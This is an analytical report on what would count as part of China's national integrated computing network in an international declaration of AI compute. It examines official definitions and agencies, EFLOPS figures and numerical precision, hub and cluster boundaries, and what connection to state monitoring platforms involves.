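# What counts as part of China's national computing network in a declaration of AI compute

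## The network, its units and what a declaration would ask

The national integrated computing network (全国一体化算力网) is a Chinese state programme to link and coordinate data centres across the country, so that users in one place can run work on machines in another. It builds on "East Data, West Computing", a 2022 project that steers computing work from the crowded eastern provinces to western ones, where land is cheap and power is plentiful. Many of these data centres hold the chips on which Chinese developers train and run AI models. If states ever agree to declare their AI computing capacity to one another, someone will have to decide which Chinese facilities to include, and "the national network" is an obvious category to use. But Chinese officials give different sizes for the network, depending on whether they count facilities in certain regions, facilities that report to a state platform,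 or all facilities in the country.

### What the official texts describe

In December 2023 five Chinese authorities issued implementation opinions on the project and the network, which later plans cite by the document number 发改数据〔2023〕1779号. They aimed to have "a preliminary comprehensive computing power infrastructure system" by the end of 2025, as Xinhua's *China accelerates building of national computing power network* (2023) put it. An official of the National Data Administration (NDA), one of the five, then defined the network in a press interview as digital infrastructure that uses information-network technology to promote the integrated scheduling and operation of all kinds of computing resources nationwide, at large scale and in high proportion. The interview appears in 鄂温克族自治旗人民政府办公室's *深入实施“东数西算”工程 促进各类各区域算力资源一体化调运* (2024), a reprint by a county government in Inner Mongolia.

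The same official listed four features of the network. New capacity is to be concentrated in the designated hub regions. Regional, provincial and city scheduling platforms are to form one system. Government guides, the market operates and society at large takes part. Computing is to work together with data and algorithms to create economic value.

The wording had hardly changed by 2026. In *China steps up efforts to build integrated nationwide computing power network* (Wang and Wu, 2026), Zhang Xianghong, who heads a national working group on data-infrastructure standards, again called the network a form of digital infrastructure for scheduling computing resources nationwide. In the same article, Guo Mingjun of the State Information Center, a research body under the state planning commission, described concentrated construction in the hubs as a defining feature. By then the network was in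 the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030. *China’s share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030* (Global Times, 2026) listed it among the plan's "six networks" of national infrastructure.

These descriptions cover what the network is for and how the state wants it to grow, but they give no rule for deciding whether a particular data centre is part of it. For example, a private company's AI cluster in a province without a hub, running only the company's own models, seems to be included under "computing resources of every kind nationwide" but excluded under "integrated scheduling", since no outside platform can send it work. The NDA official used a term from electricity, 并网 ("connecting to the grid"), for something the authorities would promote in future. A power station belongs to a grid once it is wired up, but the term would have been premature as a description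 of existing computing facilities.

The single network may still be a goal. In January 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (中国信通院), a research institute under the industry ministry, surveyed the state of interconnection. Its *算力互联网体系架构研究报告* (2026) lists telecom operators' networks, local government platforms, the China Computing Net and a supercomputing internet as parallel efforts, which had so far connected computing within industries ("strips") and within regions ("blocks"). On that description, only partial networks existed at the time.

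### Who runs what

The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state's planning ministry, has the coordinating role. The NDA official said in the 2024 interview that the commission works with the NDA, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), the cyberspace regulator and the energy administration. The commission does not claim to operate the machines. In *China to accelerate construction of computing power network*, Zhang (2026) reported that an NDRC spokesperson said market forces would play the decisive role, while the commission would coordinate and give policy guidance.

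The NDA, which opened in 2023 and sits under the NDRC, handles data policy. Its yearly report on "Digital China" contains one of the national capacity figures and covers a national trial platform for monitoring and scheduling computing facilities. According to Wang and Wu, the platform's monitoring system is at the Pengcheng Laboratory in Shenzhen.

MIIT, which regulates telecommunications and the electronics industry, has its own computing policy. In October 2023, two months before the December implementation opinions, it issued the *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023) with five partners, including the central bank and the state-assets regulator but neither the NDRC nor the NDA. A later MIIT plan, *算力互联互通行动计划* (an action plan for interconnecting computing power), cites the December opinions as part of its basis. It covers only what MIIT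 calls public computing (公共算力), and its goal is standardised interconnection of that computing nationwide by 2028. To carry out this plan, MIIT is building a second system of platforms. The scheme for them, *国家算力互联互通节点建设方案*, provides for one national node with regional and industry nodes around it.

So two official systems are connecting data centres under one programme, and the plans don't guarantee that both will reach the same ones. A July 2024 plan for greener data centres, *数据中心绿色低碳发展专项行动计划*, also makes the NDRC, MIIT, the energy administration and the NDA jointly responsible for the siting of new facilities, "according to their responsibilities". A foreign government that asked Beijing for a list of the network's data centres would therefore have to specify which body's list it wanted.

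### Intelligent computing, EFLOPS and racks

Chinese statistics divide computing into general computing, which runs on ordinary processors (CPUs); supercomputing, which serves mainly scientific work; and intelligent computing, which runs on chips suited to AI. An official glossary of data-centre terms, *名词解释*, describes an intelligent computing centre as a facility with clusters of servers built on graphics processors (GPUs), reprogrammable chips and the like, mainly for developing, training and running AI models. This definition rests mainly on hardware, so a GPU cluster used at night to render films would presumably still count. That suits a declaration well enough, because inspectors can check chips more easily than what the chips compute.

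All three are measured in EFLOPS. One EFLOPS is 10^18 floating-point operations (additions or multiplications of numbers with a decimal point) per second, which the glossary equates with the output of about 500,000 mainstream server CPUs. Chinese sources often use the PFLOPS, which is a thousandth of an EFLOPS, so 1.59 million PFLOPS is 1,590 EFLOPS.

An EFLOPS figure means little without its precision, the number of bits the chip uses to store each number. FP32 uses 32 bits and FP16 uses 16. AI models can use the less precise FP16, and AI chips have special circuits that run it many times faster. Nvidia's H100, a common yardstick, performs about 67 trillion operations per second at FP32, about 990 trillion at FP16 and about twice that at FP8, which uses 8 bits.

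The conversion from chips to EFLOPS is then a division. One EFLOPS is a million trillion operations per second, and at FP16 an H100 supplies 990 trillion of them:

10^18 ÷ (9.9 × 10^14) ≈ 1,010 chips.

The same EFLOPS takes about 3,200 of Nvidia's older A100 chips, at 312 trillion operations per second each. Restating the 1,010 H100s at FP32 would cut their declared capacity by a factor of fifteen, to less than 0.07 EFLOPS, even though the chips would be the same. A national total in EFLOPS therefore cannot be converted into a chip count without knowing the mix of chips, which the Chinese figures leave out.

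Data-centre size has a separate unit, the standard rack, which is an accounting unit of 2.5 kW of equipment power. A cabinet that draws 10 kW therefore counts as four standard racks. A server with eight H100s can draw about 10 kW, so one EFLOPS of H100s counts as roughly 500 standard racks. Rack counts are a poor guide to AI capacity because they also include storage and ordinary servers. People's Daily Online's *China's intelligent computing power ranks among the world's top* gave MIIT's count of 10.85 million standard racks in June 2025, and Global Times (2026) gave the NDA's count of 13.73 million at the end of that year. The count rose 27 per cent in those six months, while reported intelligent computing capacity doubled.

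Neither unit measures how much of the capacity is used. EFLOPS totals are based on chips running at full speed, and many run slower. 聯合新聞網's *大陸各地算力需求旺 僅七省上架率超75%* (2026) reported an analysis by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology in which only seven provinces had more than 75 per cent of their racks occupied.

### The national totals

The NDA publishes its figures for intelligent computing in its yearly report, the NDRC at news conferences and MIIT at half-yearly briefings. Lin and Zhang (2026) covered the latest MIIT briefing in *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS*. ServerNews' *Китай рассчитывает вчетверо увеличить вычислительные мощности для ИИ к 2030 году*, a Russian trade report that relays the South China Morning Post, adds an NDRC figure for July 2026. 聯合新聞網's *陸算力產業高速增長 賦能人工智能發展* (2026) and Interfax's *Китай намерен вчетверо увеличить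 общую производительность ИИ-систем к 2030 году* give the same figure for September. The first draws on China News Service and the second partly on Xinhua. The oldest figure in the table comes from 环球网's *互联互通推动算力随需获取*, a Chinese news report on MIIT's interconnection plan.

| End of | Intelligent computing (EFLOPS) | Agency | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 90 | not stated | 环球网 |
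| June 2025 | 788 | MIIT | People's Daily Online |
| December 2025 | 1,590 | NDA | Global Times |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | NDRC | Zhang |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | MIIT | Lin and Zhang |
| July 2026 | over 2,450 | NDRC | ServerNews |
| September 2026 | 2,592 | not stated | 聯合新聞網, Interfax |

The first two rows belong to different series. The NDRC put the March 2026 total at 2.5 times the level of a year before, which implies about 750 EFLOPS in March 2025. An eightfold rise in AI capacity in one quarter is implausible, and a change of precision is the more likely explanation. The official glossary expresses data-centre computing capability at FP32, whereas CGTN (2026) labels the March 2026 total FP16, and switching between the two would produce a gap of roughly that size. MIIT's 2023 action plan also supports this explanation. It set a 2025 goal of 300 EFLOPS in all, 35 per cent of it intelligent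 computing, or about 105 EFLOPS. If the 1,590 EFLOPS that the NDA reported for the end of 2025 were measured at the same precision, China would have exceeded that goal about fifteenfold.

From June 2025 on, the figures are fairly consistent. MIIT's growth rate of 177 per cent for the year to June 2026 matches its figure of 788 EFLOPS for June 2025. The NDA's head gave 780 EFLOPS in late August 2025, according to Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity ranks second globally* (2025), which is close enough to be the June figure rounded. The July 2026 figure fits less well. Reported capacity rose by at least 265 EFLOPS in the month between MIIT's June figure and the NDRC's July figure, then by no more than 142 over the following two months. Some very large sites may have opened in July, or the NDRC and MIIT may not count quite the same things. If they don't, it would be hard to treat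 either number as China's official total.

An outside projection implies about 1,370 EFLOPS for 2025, some 14 per cent below the NDA's figure. Global Times' *China’s intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026* reported that International Data Corporation, an American market-research firm, and the Chinese server maker Inspur projected 2,576.5 EFLOPS for 2026, up 87.9 per cent on the year. Inspur sells the servers in question, so the projection is not a disinterested check, but it makes it less likely that the official series is wrong by a large multiple.

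Interfax also reports a statement by the NDA's head that China's computing of all kinds exceeds 3.1 million PFLOPS, or 3,100 EFLOPS. If that figure is also for September, intelligent computing makes up at most 84 per cent of the total. A request for China's "compute" would then get an answer some 500 EFLOPS higher than a request for its "AI compute", even before anyone decides what counts as part of the network.

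### What a declaration is

A declaration here means a state's formal statement to other states or to an international body of what it holds, made so that they can check it. Under nuclear safeguards, for example, states report their nuclear material, and international inspectors compare the reports with what they find. A published total such as 2,592 EFLOPS is not a declaration in this sense, because it comes without a list of facilities that foreign inspectors could visit. To be useful to an inspector, a declaration of AI compute would have to give at least the location of each facility, the number and type of chips in it (or its capacity at a stated precision), the date of the count, and the state responsible for the site.

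Others can then check the state's declaration for correctness and completeness. The declaration is correct if everything the state has listed is true. If it lists 20,000 chips of a certain type at a site in Guizhou, for example, inspectors can visit and count them. Checking that the declaration is complete, meaning that the state has left out nothing that should be there, is much harder because inspectors can't find unlisted sites by visiting the listed ones.

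Completeness also depends on the definition in a way that correctness does not, because a missing facility is an omission only if the definition covers it. If China agreed to declare every facility that reports to the national monitoring platform, and did so honestly, its declaration would be both correct and complete. It would still leave out more than a quarter of the country's intelligent computing, according to CGTN's figures for March 2026. A state could therefore hide some of its capacity without lying if it secured a definition that excluded that capacity.

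No declaration regime for AI compute exists today. The United States and China, the two largest holders, might discuss one in the AI dialogue they agreed on in September 2026, which is the closest thing to a forum for it. According to the Chinese commerce ministry, as reported in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead the dialogue. They had already held a first session, on the risks and benefits of AI, during trade talks from 20 to 23 September, and would convene the next before the end of November. The two governments would also set up a channel for AI-related incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced both the dialogue and the channel at the close of President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. The White House's account differed mainly in vocabulary. It said the two leaders had agreed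 to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

The agreement left unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would then tell the other, as noted in InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report on the White House text. On 10 November Bessent listed what he expected from the next round, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026): an exchange of practices for testing advanced models before release, human judgment in command of the technology, and a direct channel for alerts. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) pointed out that he did not say whether the channel was working yet.

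President Donald Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese readout promised greater cooperation on AI, and NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* noted that Washington had not yet published its own account. Bessent gave a partial account on television the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports him saying there was an agreement that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), citing Xinhua, reports a broader statement from Xi that the two countries should keep AI under human control.

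So the leaders did talk about AI in November. Whether that was the planned exchange is less clear, since these reports describe a summit conversation and not a session of the dialogue that He and Bessent lead. Either way, incidents, model testing and human control are the subjects on the table, and none of them obliges either government to state how much compute it has. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, thought an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. He may well be right. The definition would still have to come before the treaty, and a negotiator who wanted to write China's network into one could draw its edge in any of four places:

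1. By location, a data centre belongs if it stands in one of the eight regions that the state has designated as national computing hubs or, more narrowly, in one of the ten clusters within them.
2. By connection, it belongs if it reports its capacity to a state platform or, more strictly, if such a platform can assign outside users' work to it.
3. By registration, it belongs if the authorities have an official record of it, such as a project filing, an energy review or an entry in a register of computing centres.
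4. By ownership, it belongs if the state owns or controls it, whether directly or through a state-owned company.

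## Located in a national hub

Location is the easiest of the four tests to apply to a building, because a new owner or network connection doesn't change the address. It is harder to apply to the published figures, because Chinese planners have designated areas of three different sizes and official statements often don't distinguish between them.

### Hubs, clusters and starting zones

Four central bodies (the NDRC, MIIT, the cyberspace regulator and the energy administration) set out hubs in eight regions in a 2021 plan, *全国一体化大数据中心协同创新体系算力枢纽实施方案*. The hubs with the most users are Chengdu-Chongqing, Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei, the Greater Bay Area (Hong Kong, Macao and nearby cities in Guangdong) and the Yangtze River Delta. Guizhou, Inner Mongolia, Gansu and Ningxia have plentiful renewable power and a suitable climate, so the planners assigned them work that can wait, such as backup and offline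 analysis.

Large data centres within the hubs were to gather in clusters. The planners allowed up to two clusters in each hub that spans several jurisdictions and one in each single-province hub, for a maximum of twelve, and they approved ten. The approval letters also gave each cluster a "starting zone" (起步区), where building was to begin. The Shanghai newspaper 新民晚报 reported in March 2022 that construction of the hubs was under way.

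| Hub | Cluster | Starting zone |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei | Zhangjiakou | Huailai, Zhangbei and Xuanhua |
| Yangtze River Delta | Demonstration Zone | Qingpu (Shanghai), Wujiang (Suzhou) and Jiashan (Jiaxing) |
| Yangtze River Delta | Wuhu | Jiujiang and Yijiang districts, and Wuwei |
| Greater Bay Area | Shaoguan | Shaoguan high-tech zone |
| Chengdu-Chongqing | Tianfu | Shuangliu, Pidu and Jianyang |
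| Chengdu-Chongqing | Chongqing | Shuitu, the Bishan part of the science city, and the economic development zone |
| Inner Mongolia | Horinger | Horinger New Area and the Jining big-data park |
| Guizhou | Gui'an | Gui'an electronic information park |
| Gansu | Qingyang | Xifeng data industry area |
| Ningxia | Zhongwei | The western cloud base in Zhongwei industrial park |

The letters define the starting zones by district, county or industrial park, but they give no comparable outer boundary for the clusters. A negotiator who wanted a boundary that could be mapped would therefore find the most precise ones around the starting zones, which are the smallest areas.

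The Yangtze River Delta Ecological Green Integrated Development Demonstration Zone (the Demonstration Zone) covers all of Qingpu, Wujiang and Jiashan, about 2,413 square kilometres according to 新民晚报 (2023). That is less than one per cent of the Yangtze River Delta, which Chinese policy usually defines as Shanghai, Jiangsu, Zhejiang and Anhui, an area of about 358,000 square kilometres.

A cluster can also lie outside the region its hub is named after. The Greater Bay Area hub's only cluster is in Shaoguan, in northern Guangdong, which is not one of the nine mainland cities normally counted as part of the Bay Area. A treaty that used the usual definition of the Bay Area would therefore leave that cluster out.

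### One building, two answers

Many buildings in Shanghai are inside the Yangtze River Delta hub but outside its clusters. The city's economy and informatization commission (上海市经济信息化委, 2023) published a list of planned data centres that met its construction guidelines, with their addresses. One was a China Unicom data centre in Lin-gang, a coastal development area in the city's south-east. Qingpu, the Shanghai part of the Demonstration Zone, is on the city's western edge. The Unicom data centre is therefore in the hub but in neither of its two clusters, and so in neither starting zone. The same is true of another listed site, run by the data-centre operator GDS at 699 Puxing Road in Minhang district.

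Each of these two projects has 3,000 "standard racks" and a design power of 18 megawatts, or 6 kW per rack. At the national figure of 2.5 kW per rack, each would have 7,200. Even if the network's boundary were settled, a declaration in racks would need to state which definition of a standard rack it used.

The choice between hub and cluster boundaries considerably changes how much capacity is declared. According to the Lin-gang Special Area Administration's *Lin-gang powers Shanghai's push to become computing hub*, Lin-gang's eight major computing centres have more than 40 EFLOPS, out of more than 120 EFLOPS of intelligent computing in Shanghai at the end of 2025. A declaration of everything in the hubs would include all of Shanghai's capacity, while one limited to the clusters would exclude the third in Lin-gang and any other capacity in the city outside Qingpu.

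Inner Mongolia has the same problem on a larger scale. Global Times gave the region's capacity in May 2026 as 315 EFLOPS, of which 297 were intelligent computing, about a seventh of the national total. (That implies a national total of about 2,080 EFLOPS, between the official figures for March and June, so the region's count is probably also at FP16.) Under the hub test, all 297 EFLOPS count. There is no matching figure for the Horinger cluster, and the nearest substitute is the figure for Hohhot, the city where Horinger New Area is. 廉 (2026) put Hohhot's total at more than 125 EFLOPS, 96 per cent of it intelligent, but the cluster's starting zone also includes the Jining park, which is in another city, Ulanqab. Hohhot aims for at least 400 EFLOPS by the end of 2026, more than the whole region had in May.

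### What designation brings

Help with energy quotas is probably the most valuable privilege. Chinese authorities limit energy use through quotas, and a large data centre needs room within them. In the 2021 plan, the four bodies promised to help arrange quotas for qualifying projects within the hubs' clusters. They made no such promise for the rest of a hub, so a project must be inside a cluster to be covered.

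The plan also provides for land and water, renewable power stations for the clusters, and direct purchases of electricity from generators, including over dedicated lines. Global Times described one such line in Inner Mongolia, which carries wind and solar power to a state-level computing cluster without using the public grid. The first phase has 360 megawatts of generating capacity and can deliver more than 700 million kilowatt-hours a year.

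Hub designation does not by itself make power cheap. Computing centres in Inner Mongolia pay about 0.33 yuan per kilowatt-hour, while those in Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei and the Yangtze River Delta, which are also hubs, pay 0.76 to 0.80. The low price comes from Inner Mongolia's wind and solar power, and a data centre in a windy province without a hub might pay a similar price.

The four bodies promised to put new internet exchange centres and backbone connection points around the hubs. An NDRC spokesperson quoted by 黃 (2026), in *《駐京專電》發改委：截至3月底我國智能算力規模188萬P，為去年兩倍*, said there were 145 trunk cables around the hubs by the end of 2025. Network delays between the hubs, and between every province and the hubs, had fallen below 20 milliseconds, so places outside the hubs also benefit from the cables.

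In return, operators in the hubs accept conditions on minimum occupancy, energy efficiency and the share of clean power they use, according to Inc. Russia (2026), a business site summarising Bloomberg and the research firm BloombergNEF. New projects in the hubs must cover more than 80 per cent of their yearly electricity use from renewable sources, directly or with certificates.

### Building elsewhere

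The policy discourages large data centres outside the hubs but does not ban them. Under the 2021 plan, other regions were to build centres of moderate size for local needs and connect them to a neighbouring hub. The planners also kept the option of adding hubs later. In the implementation opinions of December 2023, the five authorities set a target for the hub regions to account for at least 60 per cent of the country's new computing capacity by the end of 2025, which allows up to 40 per cent to go elsewhere. In August 2025 the head of the NDA said that the hub regions' share was more than 60 per cent, as CGTN (2025) reported.

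Provinces have added their own rules. In 2022 the Gansu government's General Office (甘肃省人民政府办公厅) issued *关于支持全国一体化算力网络国家枢纽节点(甘肃)建设运营的若干措施*, which directed new data centres of 3,000 standard racks or more to the planned area of the Gansu hub and, until 2025, to the Qingyang cluster. The office also told city and county governments not to offer land or tax concessions to new data centres outside the cluster. Both rules apply only "in principle", which in Chinese regulations usually leaves room for exceptions.

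ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, seems to be building a computing centre outside the hubs. In 2025 the environment bureau of Datong, a city in Shanxi province, approved the power supply for the centre's second phase (大同市生态环境局, *关于火山云太行算力中心项目二期工程220kV输变电工程环境影响报告表的批复*, 2025). The applicant's name, 火山云, suggests ByteDance's cloud business. The approved 220-kilovolt substation has two working transformers of 150 megavolt-amperes each and a third in reserve, which can supply up to about 300 megawatts. If all of that went to servers with eight H100s each, at 10 kW per server, they would provide about 240 EFLOPS. The real figure must be well below that, since cooling takes a share, substations have spare capacity and the site may hold many ordinary servers. But it could still be one of the larger AI sites in China, and the hub test would exclude all of it, even though the two counties that the project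 covers border Hebei, which is in a hub.

The state has also begun to treat some places outside the hubs much like hubs. The NDRC spokesperson described the layout as "8+10+3": eight hubs, ten clusters and three areas for coordinating computing with electricity supply. 黃's report of the news conference does not name the three areas, but Xinjiang and Qinghai are likely candidates. 新疆日报's *算力起势* (2026), from the regional party newspaper, describes Xinjiang as a pilot province for such coordination, enjoying the same policies as the eight hubs. Qinghai became a pilot province in 2024 and had 22 EFLOPS at the end of 2025, according to People's Daily Online. A treaty that referred to "the national hubs" without listing them would let Beijing decide later whether to include such places.

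### The hubs' share of the total

At the end of 2025 the hubs held 1,388 of the country's 1,590 EFLOPS of intelligent computing, or 87 per cent. For March 2026, CGTN gave their share only as "more than 80 percent". Internet Info Agency (2026), a minor outlet, quoted the director of the National Institute of Data Development as saying that the hubs held nearly 90 per cent at the end of June. Xinhua's *截至7月底我国智算总规模达到245万PFLOPS* (高 and 向, 2026) gives the newest figure, from the NDA, but that figure covers the three additional areas as well as the hubs.

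| Date | Intelligent computing in the hubs (EFLOPS) | National total (EFLOPS) | Hub share |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 174 | 748 | 23% |
| Mid-2025 | 620 | 780 | 79% |
| December 2025 | 1,388 | 1,590 | 87% |
| March 2026 | not stated | 1,882 | more than 80% |
| June 2026 | not stated | 2,400 | nearly 90% |
| July 2026 | not stated | 2,450 | over 85%, including the three areas |

The 2026 shares are too loosely worded to show a trend. "More than 80" and "over 85" could both describe a share of 88, and the July count added three areas, which makes it even harder to compare with June's.

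The June row helps explain why the national total jumps from MIIT's 2,185 EFLOPS at the end of June to the NDRC's figure of over 2,450 a month later. The institute's director put the June total at 2,400, up 50.9 per cent from the end of 2025, which implies an end-2025 total almost identical to the NDA's 1,590. On his figures, capacity rose by only about 50 EFLOPS in July. The jump probably comes from switching between two official counts that differ by about 215 EFLOPS, or a tenth of the total.

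### The figure of 215.5 EFLOPS

The first row of the table is odd. In May 2025 People's Daily, citing the NDA, reported that the eight hubs had 215.5 EFLOPS of computing of all kinds at the end of March, 80.8 per cent of it intelligent. That is 174 EFLOPS of intelligent computing. Nine months later the hubs had 1,388 EFLOPS of it, eight times as much, while the national total had about doubled.

Between March and the middle of 2025, the hubs' reported intelligent computing rose by 446 EFLOPS, from 174 to 620, while the national total rose by at most 40, from 748 to MIIT's 788. The national total includes the hubs, so construction cannot explain their increase unless hundreds of EFLOPS elsewhere closed or moved into the hubs within a few months. The NDA must have changed either the numerical precision it used or the set of facilities it counted.

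The switch from FP32 to FP16 that probably caused the break in the national series explains the hub figures less well. In the older series, the whole country had 90 EFLOPS at the end of 2024, so the hubs alone can hardly have had 174 three months later. Yet 174 is too small for the new series. The switch would also raise the rating of an Nvidia H100 about fifteenfold, whereas the hub figure rose 3.6-fold by mid-2025. Other chips have different ratios, so a change of precision could still be part of the explanation.

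The other possibility is that the early figure covered fewer facilities, perhaps only those in the clusters or only those that had sent in data. Local figures make this plausible. Guizhou passed 150 EFLOPS in 2025, nearly three times its 2024 level, according to China Daily (2026), so it had a little over 50 at the end of 2024. The Qingyang cluster had more than 50 by the summer of 2025, according to *Intelligent Computing Leadership, Computing Power Network Collaboration, and Green, Low-Carbon Development* (2025) in People's Posts and Telecommunications News. Together they would make up nearly half of the 215.5, leaving little more than 100 EFLOPS for the six other hubs, including Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong. That seems far too low for whole regions, though it might be right for their clusters alone. The comparison is rough because neither local figure is given with its numerical precision,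 and the Qingyang one is from a few months later.

Narrower coverage is therefore the better guess, but the NDA has published no explanation. People's Posts and Telecommunications News printed the 215.5 in the same article as MIIT's national figure of 748, without comment. Comparing the two would suggest that about 71% of China's AI computing was outside the hubs, but the figures for a few months later show about a fifth. Xinhua did state the precision, FP16, when it reported the national total for the end of 2025. Readers need to know both precision and coverage to avoid mistaking a change of method for rapid growth in capacity.

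### Chongqing's computing in Xinjiang

Chongqing, a hub city in the south-west, plans to use AI computing built in Xinjiang, some 2,000 kilometres away. Under the city's June 2026 plan, *重庆市建设新型能源算力枢纽实施方案*, companies are to help build a "Chongqing (Xinjiang) computing base" with clusters of at least 10,000 chips. New high-speed lines are to connect the base to Chongqing. On the Xinjiang side, the NDA has assigned the project to the city of Hami, according to 新疆日报.

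The machines in Hami are in Xinjiang, outside all eight hubs, but official accounts tend to credit them to Chongqing. CCTV's *算力网加速织就 八大枢纽各展所长* (2026) presented the project as an achievement of the Chengdu-Chongqing hub. It described sending data from Chongqing to Xinjiang, training models there using wind and solar power, and sending the results back.

Chongqing's own targets also count "schedulable" intelligent computing, which the city aims to raise from 30 EFLOPS in 2025 to 50 in 2026 and 100 in 2027. A 2025 draft of the plan, 重庆市大数据发展局's *重庆市建设新型能源算力枢纽实施方案（2025—2027年）*, defined a nearly identical indicator as the sum of the intelligent computing that the hub centrally schedules. Under that definition, a machine in Hami counts towards Chongqing's total once Chongqing can schedule work on it.

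Xinjiang has its own target of 60 EFLOPS by the end of 2026. Adding this to Chongqing's target of 50 EFLOPS for the same date would count some machines twice, and neither government has published how many. If the NDA's hub total relies on what the hubs report, it may already include machines in Xinjiang.

Karamay, also in Xinjiang, has a similar scheme with Shanghai. Longgang, a district of Shenzhen, has put the first 6.6 EFLOPS of its "computing resource pool" in Gui'an, Guizhou, according to 龙岗区政务和数据局's *区政务和数据局关于报送第20260064号提案答复意见的函*. Guizhou and the Greater Bay Area are both hubs, so confusion about where to count Longgang's compute affects only how much each hub has, while the same confusion about Hami changes the total for all eight hubs.

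A declaration could avoid the problem by listing each chip under its physical location and recording the user separately. The 100 EFLOPS that Chongqing wants for 2027 would then be split between Chongqing and Xinjiang. A declaration that covered only the hubs would omit the Xinjiang part, even though a hub city was using those chips.

### What an inspector could check

The location test is attractive to an inspector because much of the evidence is outdoors. Satellite images can show large buildings, cooling equipment and substations, and which side of a boundary they are on. The Datong project needs about 46 kilometres of overhead line on 128 towers, which would be hard to hide. Its public approval document gives the voltage and the number of transformers, so a foreign analyst can estimate the maximum load without visiting.

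Electricity use is a second check, and Chinese officials already compile it by hub. am730's *首份AI及能源發展年度報告 全國算力用電量年均增逾千億度* reports, citing the energy administration, that power use by computing in the eight hubs grew by an average of 39.5 per cent a year over the past three years, and by 66.5 per cent a year in Inner Mongolia. If a state declared an eightfold rise in capacity while power use grew by less than half, inspectors would have good reason to ask what had changed, because newer chips do more work per watt but not nearly enough to explain such a gap.

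Neither method can show what is inside a building. A 300-megawatt site may hold AI chips or ordinary servers, and chips are small enough to move by lorry from a declared site to an undeclared one across the provincial border. A regional boundary would encourage such moves, because the chips would no longer have to be declared. A treaty covering the whole country would remove this incentive.

A data centre's address is also a poor guide to who is responsible for its machines and who can use them. In Ulanqab, more than thirty companies have data centres in a single development zone, and 聯合新聞網 names Alibaba, Huawei, ByteDance, Kuaishou and Apple among the firms that the city has attracted. Under the hub test, the servers of Apple, an American company, would count as part of China's national network just as a private Chinese campus would. A company in Horinger may run only its own models and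 accept no outside work, but its chips still count. A large computing node at Zhengzhou is excluded however many users it serves, because its province has no hub.

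## Connected to a state monitoring or scheduling platform

The Zhengzhou node takes work from users in other provinces through a state-backed network, so a connection test would include it, although the hub test excludes it. Connection also fits the official definition of the network better than location does, because that definition is about scheduling computing across the country. But Chinese officials use the word "connected" (接入) for at least three different relationships between a data centre and a platform.

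A data centre is *monitored* if it reports its capacity and utilisation to a state platform. The platform's operator can add up the reported figures but need not be able to send the data centre work. Capacity is *listed* if its owner has also registered it under an official identifier, so that customers can search for and rent it. Capacity is *schedulable* if a platform can assign outside users' work to it.

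Counting the compute that the national platform monitors gives a much larger total than counting what it can schedule. In its report for 2025, which Global Times summarised, the NDA said that the platform monitored 1,129 facilities and could schedule 110 EFLOPS, which is 7 per cent of the national total of 1,590 EFLOPS at the end of the year. Three months later the platform monitored 1,370 EFLOPS, more than twelve times the 110 EFLOPS it had been able to schedule.

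### What a data centre sends in Xiamen

Xiamen is a port city in Fujian, a province without a hub. Its technical instructions for joining the city's platform, *厦门市算力调度服务平台统一接口文档* (2025), show what monitoring involves:

1. The platform's operator gives each computing centre an identity code and secret keys for encrypting and signing its messages.
2. Every day the centre's own software compiles an inventory of its resource pools, servers and storage. It lists every accelerator card separately, with the brand, the model, the rated speed and the server that holds it.
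3. The software adds the centre's customers, by name and company code, and the number of PFLOPS each one rents, split into Chinese and Nvidia chips. For each customer it also gives the load on the machines in each of the day's 24 hours.
4. It encrypts and signs the report and sends it to the platform.
5. In separate messages, the centre uploads its customers' contracts, with their value, dates and intended use.

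The card-by-card list would give a foreign inspector the mix of chips that the published EFLOPS totals leave out.

The reports still have gaps that would matter in a declaration. They identify a pool by name and number but have no fields for its address or for numerical precision. Where a card's speed is a range, the centre enters the highest figure. The sample entries list both the Atlas 300T Pro and the Atlas 300I Duo, two Huawei cards, at 280 trillion operations per second. Huawei rates the first at 280 for FP16, but the second reaches 280 only with 8-bit integers and manages 140 at FP16. A centre that had only the second card and copied the sample figure would report twice its FP16 capacity.

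The centre's overall "usage rate" is the share of capacity that customers have rented, so it is also easy to misread. If customers have rented 50 of 100 PFLOPS, the rate is 50 per cent even when every chip is idle. Only the hourly figures for each customer measure the actual load.

Under these instructions, all the data goes from the centre to the platform. Although the platform's name includes the word "scheduling", the instructions contain no command it could use to start a job on the centre's machines. Xiamen may have another interface for that. If a centre used only this one, the platform could monitor it but could not schedule jobs on it.

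### What suppliers promise in Shanghai

On 3 June 2026 Shanghai's data bureau and communications administration invited companies to apply by 15 June to become "computing ecosystem partners". Under the notice, *关于征集第一批算力生态合作伙伴的通知* (2026), a supplier brings its computing into the scheduling system of two platforms, one for monitoring and scheduling in the city and one for interconnection in the Yangtze River Delta. It also undertakes to report the type and amount of its computing and to provide a stable service to users in Shanghai. The notice does not specify whether a supplier must bring in all its machines or may choose some of them.

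Joining is voluntary. Companies apply, experts review the applications and the city publishes the names of those it accepts. Partners get introductions to customers and official recommendations, and some may receive policy support or funding. The partnership should last at least a year "in principle", so a supplier can presumably leave after that. MIIT's action plan for interconnection also provides for common rules on connecting, operating and leaving.

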